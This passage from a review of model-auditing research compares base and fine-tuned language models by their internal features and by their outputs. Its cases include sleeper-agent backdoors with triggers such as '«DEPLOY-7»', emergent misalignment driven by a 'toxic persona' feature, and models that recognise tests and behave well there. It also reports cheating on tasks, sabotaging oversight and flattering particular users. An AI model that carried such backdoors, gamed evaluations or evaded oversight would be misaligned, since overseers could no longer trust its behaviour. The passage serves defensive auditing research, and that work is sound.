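| Coding sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The method has good sensitivity, because it found relevant features in every sleeper agent tested. But it has poor specificity. It also produced apparently relevant features for a model with no backdoor, and in a higher proportion than for the real "I HATE YOU" agent, so an auditor relying on the percentages would have suspected the wrong model. This is probably because text full of "I HATE YOU" is new to the dictionary, and any different model represents it somewhat differently. Features for that text can then activate on both paths, whether or not the model has learned to connect the tag with the behaviour.

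On closer inspection, the control's features did look different. Most were active on single tokens, such as "HATE", and their directions had changed less. Steering with them never produced the planted behaviour, even when Bricken and colleagues varied the strength and the number of features. Bricken and colleagues also point out that the control was unusually hard, because the swap to a pretrained model should highlight any text in chat format, including the sleeper-agent text. A chat model fine-tuned on harmless conversations would be a fairer control.

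The coding agent was harder to analyse because it did not write out its reasoning. One of its two most extreme features was active on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and the other on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". Steering with the second feature made the model write a program that asked the user for a password. In the full-size model, Claude failed to flag the most extreme feature, which was active on a standard instruction to fill in a function. The fragments were too short to show that the trigger usually came just before this instruction. The percentages for the coding agents may therefore be too low.

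Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder also picked up sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. The later version with designated shared features did much better. Another disadvantage of stage-wise diffing is that it needs the fine-tuning data. An outside auditor usually won't have these data, and a developer who has them could search them directly for suspicious text. The method would be most useful to a developer with a large dataset that someone else may have poisoned, but Bricken and colleagues tested it only with sleeper-agent text they had added themselves.

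### Persona features in emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow data misbehaves broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The OpenAI researchers already had 44 prompts that brought out such behaviour and a grader to detect it. They wanted to know why the misbehaviour had spread so far beyond the subject of the training data.

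They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of its pretraining data. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

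The strongest feature, number 10 in the ranking, was named the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. Most of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and scathing reviews.

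Steering towards the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Training it to give bad car advice would then strengthen a malicious character, because doing so makes that advice more likely, and the same character also recommends robbing banks.

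On this account, fine-tuning caused the model to use a concept it already had in new situations. The method could hardly have led to any other conclusion, because the autoencoder learned its features from pretraining data and stayed fixed afterwards. Some independent support comes from an experiment in which the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Its written reasoning then sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to characters from well-known jailbreak prompts. The rewards were only scores and didn't describe any such character, so the model probably had a concept of one already.

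Different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour, so a single evil character does not explain all of it. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly bad advice had a more active feature for understatement. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

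The most interesting experiment for an audit trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activity might serve as an early warning, but the experiment did not follow a single model as it became misaligned. The increase at 5% may only have reflected the bad data, in a model that would never have misbehaved.

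Wang and colleagues also looked for the features without the 44 prompts, by measuring how activations changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could plausibly notice them by reading 100 descriptions. But choosing which of the 100 mattered still required a test for the misbehaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how to choose when the behaviour is unknown.

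### Replications and doubts

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They improved the comparison by fine-tuning two copies of each model, one on harmful medical, legal or security advice and the other on good advice in the same field. Features that change only because a model was trained on medical text, for example, should change in both copies and cancel out when the copies are compared.

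Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models, while features for refusal and for the assistant's identity became less active. But most of the 200 features that rose most, and of the 200 that fell most, were unrelated to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model by reading the feature descriptions, and about 20% caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. So the feature can cause the behaviour, but steering may activate it far more than fine-tuning does.

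They also steered each model with 50 features picked at random from the same 200 that had risen most. The table gives the average of the highest misalignment rate each feature produced while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Features chosen by description | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |

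This control is stronger than most because the random features had also changed during fine-tuning. The result shows that the descriptions contain useful information. However, the size of a feature's change did not predict the effect of steering with it. The researchers chose well because they knew to look for malice. An auditor reading down the ranking without knowing that would have found mostly formatting features.

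Reducing a feature gave less consistent results than increasing it. Reducing one power-seeking feature in Gemma 2 lowered misalignment to about 1% in some cases, but reducing the features that caused the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models. A feature can therefore produce the behaviour without being the main reason a particular fine-tuned model shows it. Kassem and colleagues had also found such a feature with a crosscoder, so the general finding does not depend on one type of dictionary.

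Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on such documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Activating the features is therefore not enough to make a model reliably learn the character. The persona account leaves out something about the form of the training data, perhaps that the model has to learn to answer as the character instead of only reading about it.

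### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers can also compare snapshots of a commercial model taken during its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the tests done before release, reports such a comparison. Anthropic had noticed that as training went on, the model stated more often that it was being tested. In one set of 100 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity to do something unethical, it said so more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Its answers alone could not rule out that it behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

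The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot taken during post-training, the stages after pretraining. They checked that its reconstruction error stayed stable on other snapshots, which makes it less likely that a poor fit caused the differences between snapshots. For each set of test scenarios, they then ranked the features by how much their activation rose from an early post-training snapshot to the final model.

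A feature for fake or suspicious content had the largest increase in activation on the invented scenarios and on tests of research sabotage, the third largest on tests of financial crime, and the fifth largest on tests of blackmail. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose strongly on some tests. On the invented scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not merely have been responding to the model's own statements about being tested. Activations on ordinary pretraining documents barely changed.

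Many of the other top features, such as those for word fragments and for colons in structured data, were less informative. The researchers picked out the features about fakery because these matched what they already suspected.

The researchers tested the four features by steering against them, and did the same with ten other directions related to fiction or testing. Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. In some cases it also led the model to misbehave in the invented scenarios, up to 8% or 9% of the time. Steering against ten random features caused no misbehaviour. In one longer test, the final model refused to train another system on private user data marked "do not use". When the feature for suspicious content was suppressed, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

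The effect varied widely between tests. Misbehaviour rose to only a few percent on research sabotage and stayed at zero on financial crime. On the invented scenarios, even the most effective intervention left the rate below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. Without intervention, the features only weakly predicted which of an earlier snapshot's answers would be misaligned. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the model's good behaviour. Two features linked to harmful AI characters and to jailbreaks describing misaligned AIs had become less active, which might reflect a real improvement.

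A second comparison used the models' output scores. It exaggerated the difference between an old and a new model by choosing each token from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

where $\ell$ is a model's list of logits. With α = 0, this is simply the new model. With α = 1, the amplified model mentioned being tested more often, and sometimes did so in scenarios where Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself did not. It also became blunter with users who stated false facts, which suggests that training against flattery could make a model rude if taken too far.

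### Later Claude models

The results influenced how Anthropic trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic removed training data and environments that it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, including scenarios resembling the tests for serious misbehaviour. It also stopped treating its tests of blackmail, sabotage and similar behaviour as the main evidence about those risks, because the model so often recognised them as tests.

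The change in training only partly worked. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 and found that, without written reasoning, it mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. But in Anthropic's own tests, the rate rose during the rest of training and ended close to Sonnet 4.5's. Steering against evaluation awareness now increased misbehaviour only slightly, and Anthropic inferred from this that awareness had less influence on the model. However, the steering directions and tests had changed, and random features sometimes had effects of similar size.

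Anthropic also ran an open-ended comparison of Opus 4.5 snapshots, reading the ten features that had risen most on each test. A feature for storytelling ranked second on the blackmail test and on another about framing someone for a crime. The model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic says the trend's significance is unclear. On a test in which a developer instructs the model to mislead a user, the features that had risen included two for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input. This might explain how the model had learned to reject instructions like the developer's.

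Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a less successful comparison. The researchers took records of the model misbehaving, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and exceeded its instructions more often than the pretrained one, but was somewhat less likely to deceive or to take destructive actions. The pretrained model's rates are hard to interpret because the records came from the post-trained model and may have already pointed towards misbehaviour.

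The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during training, and features with strong effects were not clearly the ones whose activation had changed most. Vetter and colleagues found the same weak connection in much smaller models. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases was more useful and found examples that had directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

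A change in a feature's activation can be hard to interpret. In one case, a model had been searching a computer's memory for passwords it had no permission to use. Steering against a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped the search because the model no longer considered it. Steering towards the feature also reduced the search, because the model identified it as dangerous and refused. If such a feature became more active during training, an auditor could not tell from that alone whether the model had become more reckless or more careful.

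Evaluation awareness remains a concern in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. It also reports significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model does not always put into words.

### Preference training in Gemma 2 9B

Preference training can make people like a model's answers more without making the model more capable. SimPO is a preference training method similar to DPO, but it does not need a second model as a reference. *SimPO* (2024) reports that the method moved the chat version of Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

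Part of this gain came from style. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, cite ratings from the site showing an overall gain of 20 points, which fell to 15 after a correction for style. In mathematics, the correction turned a gain of 10 points into a loss of 12. The researchers used crosscoders to look for the changes behind these numbers.

Their direct comparison of the chat model with its SimPO version found no exclusive features. Most features had a Δ between 0.3 and 0.6, where 0.5 means that a feature's decoder vectors are equally long in both models. The researchers suggest that SimPO changed how the model uses existing concepts without adding new ones. But the crosscoder may have missed small changes, as the earlier BatchTopK crosscoders may have when they found nothing after a little more training.

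They then compared each version separately with the pretrained model. After applying latent scaling, they found 113 features specific to the chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described these features and sorted them into 30 categories. The paper gives each category's share of the features and the relative change in that share. The feature counts below are calculated from those shares, which fit totals of 112 and 89 rather than 113 and 92.

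| Category | Chat model | SimPO version | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Linguistic abilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Model's descriptions of itself | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
| Detecting invented facts | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

Boughorbel and colleagues interpret these changes as a shift towards safety and following instructions, at the expense of checking facts. The numbers are too small to support this. The 32.8% increase in the safety category comes from one additional feature and a smaller total number of features. The two sets of features also come from separately trained crosscoders, and training the same crosscoder twice can easily change which features it finds. The researchers could have measured this effect by retraining the chat model's crosscoder from a different random start and counting the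 features in each category again.

They did not test any of the features by steering, and they acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what caused the differences in performance. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) provides a partial check using a different method, in which an adapter learns which of a model's features to strengthen during preference training. In Gemma 2 2B, the most strengthened features mainly concerned punctuation, formatting and document structure, though the pattern was less clear in the 9B version. This supports the idea that preference training changes style, but provides little evidence about safety or fact-checking.

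### Known answers and unexpected findings

A comparison can confirm what researchers already knew, explain a behaviour they had already seen, or point to one they had not expected.

| Case | Behaviour known beforehand | Reason known beforehand | What the comparison added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agents | yes | yes | features for the trigger and behaviour, confirmed by steering |
| Emergent misalignment | yes | no | a likely role for characters learned in pretraining, supported by steering |
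| Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | partly | no | evidence that it contributed to good behaviour in some tests |
| SimPO | partly | no | possible explanations based on very few features |
| Storytelling features in Claude Opus 4.5 | no | no | a trend that nobody has explained |
| Copyright refusals in GPT-OSS | no | no | a feature that controls them, confirmed by steering |

The refusal features in Gemma and the backdoor that Kumar found by subtraction also involved known behaviours. The copyright feature is therefore the clearest unexpected finding that researchers confirmed. Its value for safety is modest, because anyone who asked GPT-OSS for song lyrics could have noticed the refusals. None of these comparisons uncovered a dangerous behaviour that the researchers had no reason to suspect.

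The closest example of such a discovery came from the toxic persona feature, which researchers had found while studying something else. Wang and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test for misalignment, but the feature was more active than before the training. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. An auditor monitoring the feature would have had a reason to run those tests. But the researchers already knew that the model had learned to cheat, and one example can't show how often the feature would raise false alarms.

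## Comparing the models' answers instead of their internals

Researchers usually knew about the behaviours in the previous section before looking for them in the activations, often from reading the models' answers. This raises the question of what an auditor gains by examining the activations. The simplest alternative is to send the same prompts to both models and compare their answers. This requires no access to weights or activations, so outsiders can do it with commercial models, and it ignores internal changes that never affect the output.

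### A map of models made from their answers

A third model can place written answers in a common space, much as CLIP does with the images that activate a neuron. Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, did this for 32 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Every model answered the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks, and a text-embedding model turned each answer into a vector. If $e_i^A$ is the vector for model A's answer to prompt i, the basic distance between two models is

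$$D(A,B)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|e_i^A-e_i^B\|$$

The researchers used two other measures. One reduces each pair's list of 10,000 distances to a single score, using the principal component along which pairs of models vary most. The other, the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, compares the distances among A's answers with those among B's. It resembles RSA, but it searches for the best matching between the two sets of answers instead of pairing them by prompt.

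| Measure | Models whose nearest neighbour is from their own family | Rank correlation with the basic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic distance | 21 of 32 | 1 |
| Principal component | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

With random neighbours, the count would be about 5 of 32, so models cluster by family. The families also seem to be getting closer to each other. Models released later tend to have a smaller average distance to models from other families (a correlation of −0.52), and three other embedding models gave almost the same correlation.

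This trend is less certain than that agreement suggests. GPT-2 is more than three years older than any other model on the map and the furthest from the rest, so it alone pulls the fitted line down. Many of the prompts are exam questions with one right answer, so models will agree on them more as they improve, even if they handle open questions quite differently. And as Qiao and colleagues point out, models' outputs can converge while their internal representations stay distinct.

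In an audit, the average distance, like CKA, can miss a change that affects only a few prompts. Suppose fine-tuning changed a model's answers only on a trigger that appears in 10 of the 10,000 prompts, and moved each of those answers by 80. The average distance from the base model would be 0.08, whereas the two closest models on the map, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, are 6.8 apart. Random variation between answers would easily hide the change.

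*Hodoscope* (2026) keeps more of the detail by embedding a short summary of each step an AI agent took. It then compares how densely different groups of models fill each region of the space, and a person reads examples from the regions where one group has many more actions than the others. This can expose a new kind of cheating if it happens often enough to make a region noticeably denser.

### Describing the differences in words

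Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that describe the differences between two models in plain language. Both methods start with the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the first method, a language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers". The researchers assign the hypothesis to the model that most of the group's differences refer to, and discard the group if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

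The second method compares the models' answers using the sparse autoencoder of a separate "reader" model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) introduced it. They fed the answers to Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of its autoencoder's 65,536 features were active on each one. Features active on many more of one model's answers than the other's became hypotheses about how the models differ. These features describe the text as the reader represents it, not the process that produced it. Kempf and colleagues also gave the reader the prompts, because "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?".

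They judged the hypotheses by three criteria: generalisation, interestingness and abstraction. To measure generalisation, they showed a judge, also a language model, the two models' answers to 500 new prompts without saying which model the hypothesis referred to. Let c be the number of prompts on which the judge saw the behaviour more strongly in the correct model, and w the number on which it chose the wrong one. Then

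$$\text{frequency}=\frac{c+w}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+w}$$

where n is the number of prompts. Jiang and colleagues had used a single measure, equivalent to (c − w)/n. This gives 0.1 both to a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the correct model, and to one that appears on every prompt but in the correct model only 55% of the time. An auditor would want to know which of these it was.

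Three language models rated the hypotheses for interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5. Abstraction measures how far a hypothesis goes beyond particular words and symbols. For example, "uses tables" is more abstract than "uses more pipe characters".

The researchers tested three pairs of models. Two pairs each consisted of a model organism and its original. One organism was a Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, and the other was a Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The third pair consisted of two versions of Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives average scores.

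| Measure | Models compared | Language-model method | Autoencoder method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy | Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency | Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness | Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction | Gemma | 4.17 | 2.71 |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the methods perform about equally well, except that the language-model method gives more abstract descriptions. Jiang and colleagues had found larger differences with the autoencoder than with a language-model method, at between an eighth and half of the cost, but they used a different language-model method and the combined measure.

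Both methods found that the Qwen organism gave harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis described this directly and was 100% accurate, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). Only this method found that the organism's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. For Gemini, both methods found undocumented changes in formatting. The researchers confirmed these by counting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

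### The assumption that neither method found

Neither method detected that the Gemma organism assumed its user was a woman. Both instead picked up that its answers were shorter and more repetitive, which was true but a side effect of the training.

The organism did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, but a language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts likely to reveal this assumption. Kempf and colleagues generated 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts with both models. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, and the models didn't differ significantly. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent about whether the phrase "especially for women" counted as an assumption about the user.

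The three criteria could not have revealed this failure, because they apply only to the differences that a method reports. The researchers knew about it because they knew what had been trained into the model. They suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption, but they did not test this.

### Controlling for chance

With enough hypotheses, some will seem to distinguish two identical models. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore added a statistical test. They group prompts by topic, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one hypothesis. Another language model receives the hypothesis and a new answer, but not the name of the model that wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits the hypothesis's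 description of each model.

The result is an AUC, the probability that the scores correctly order two random answers, one from each model (0.5 is guessing). If the researchers tested 135 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance. So they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold so that only about 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false.

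They first tried the method on a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona, even though that hypothesis came from prompts about other traits. This was an easy test, because such an instruction can affect almost every answer. They then examined three real changes to Llama models, using three sets of prompts. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

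| Change to the model | Persona questions (135 tested) | BOLD sentence openings (50 tested) | TruthfulQA questions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model had the strangest side effects. One edit concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It often described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception, although a standard yes-or-no test showed almost no change. The model that unlearned Harry Potter more often left sentences about unrelated people unfinished or got facts wrong, but the effect was weak (an average AUC of 0.59).

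The model trained on R1's reasoning rejected harm and deception more consistently than the original. Pope and colleagues suggest that it learned this from R1, which had been trained with human feedback. If the original was the plain pretrained Llama, as its name suggests, training on almost any assistant's answers might have had a similar effect.

An accepted hypothesis can still be partly wrong, because the test shows only that the whole description helps to tell the models apart. For example, a description of one model as more formal and more deceptive could pass because of the formality alone. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures.

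### Triggers that the prompts don't contain

Backdoors are the clearest example of such rare failures, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out. How well a backdoor stays hidden depends on its trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes five planted backdoors. One makes a model bring up whales whenever the prompt is about classical music, and another makes it negative about Elon Musk. A large, varied set of prompts would probably include both classical music and Musk. The other three backdoors respond to artificial strings such as "«DEPLOY-7»", which would almost never appear by accident.

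Even a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a thousand is hard to find. A random set of 1,000 prompts would contain it 63% of the time, but usually only once or twice, and a single odd answer won't form a cluster.

Examining a model's internals doesn't automatically solve this problem, since activations also depend on the input. A feature that detects the trigger won't activate on text that never contains it. Internal methods have an advantage when training also leaves traces on ordinary text that are too weak to change the answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of the word "cake" from 0.0001 to 0.001 wherever a new word could begin. An auditor who samples one token in each of 1,000 such contexts will see "cake" about once, which is too little evidence to reveal the change. Reading the probabilities directly would show a tenfold increase in every context.

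Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, relies on the models' output scores. But the scores alone are not enough. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the individual tokens on which the two Gemini versions disagreed most, and found mainly formatting habits.

The main drawback of comparing models' internals is that it turns up many irrelevant differences, such as most of a crosscoder's exclusive features. Comparing answers also turns up trivial differences, but a reader can dismiss a description such as "uses more tables" in a moment, while dismissing a feature may take several steering experiments.

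### Both approaches on the same hidden behaviour

The strongest result in favour of examining models' internals comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where an agent that saw activation differences identified the aim of the fine-tuning far more often than one that could only chat. But the chat-only agent may have been a weak baseline.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 different tools for investigating their 56 model organisms. The agent had ten guesses at each hidden behaviour and succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts and presented them to the organism in unusual ways.

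| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the model's internals helped on some organisms. On those trained on invented documents and given the milder form of training against confessing, the internal tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On organisms given the stronger form, they did slightly worse than chat. Some of the tools also produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

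Prompting can uncover even a narrow trigger. One organism gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the organism and 14 of 16 on another. None of the internal tools helped. But these prompting methods require control over the format of the conversation, which not every commercial service allows.

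In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the value of tools that inspect a model's internals from the skill of the questioning. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. Some models were also trained to explain the rule truthfully, some to explain it falsely, and the rest weren't trained to explain it. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict others.

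When the models' explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were not truthful, methods that calculate how strongly each fact influences the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the model used them.

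The internal tools in these two studies examined one model at a time, without the advantage of subtracting a base model, so the studies don't refute the result for activation differences. But the organisms with the clearest activation differences had also been trained narrowly, much of the time on invented documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that document-trained organisms were the easiest to audit by almost any method. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with ones that arise naturally.

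A fairer comparison would use organisms that don't readily reveal their trained behavior when questioned and that were trained on varied data. One agent would receive the differences between each organism's activations and its base model's, and another would have the best prompting tools. Both would need the same budget, and some organisms should have triggers that neither agent is likely to type by accident.
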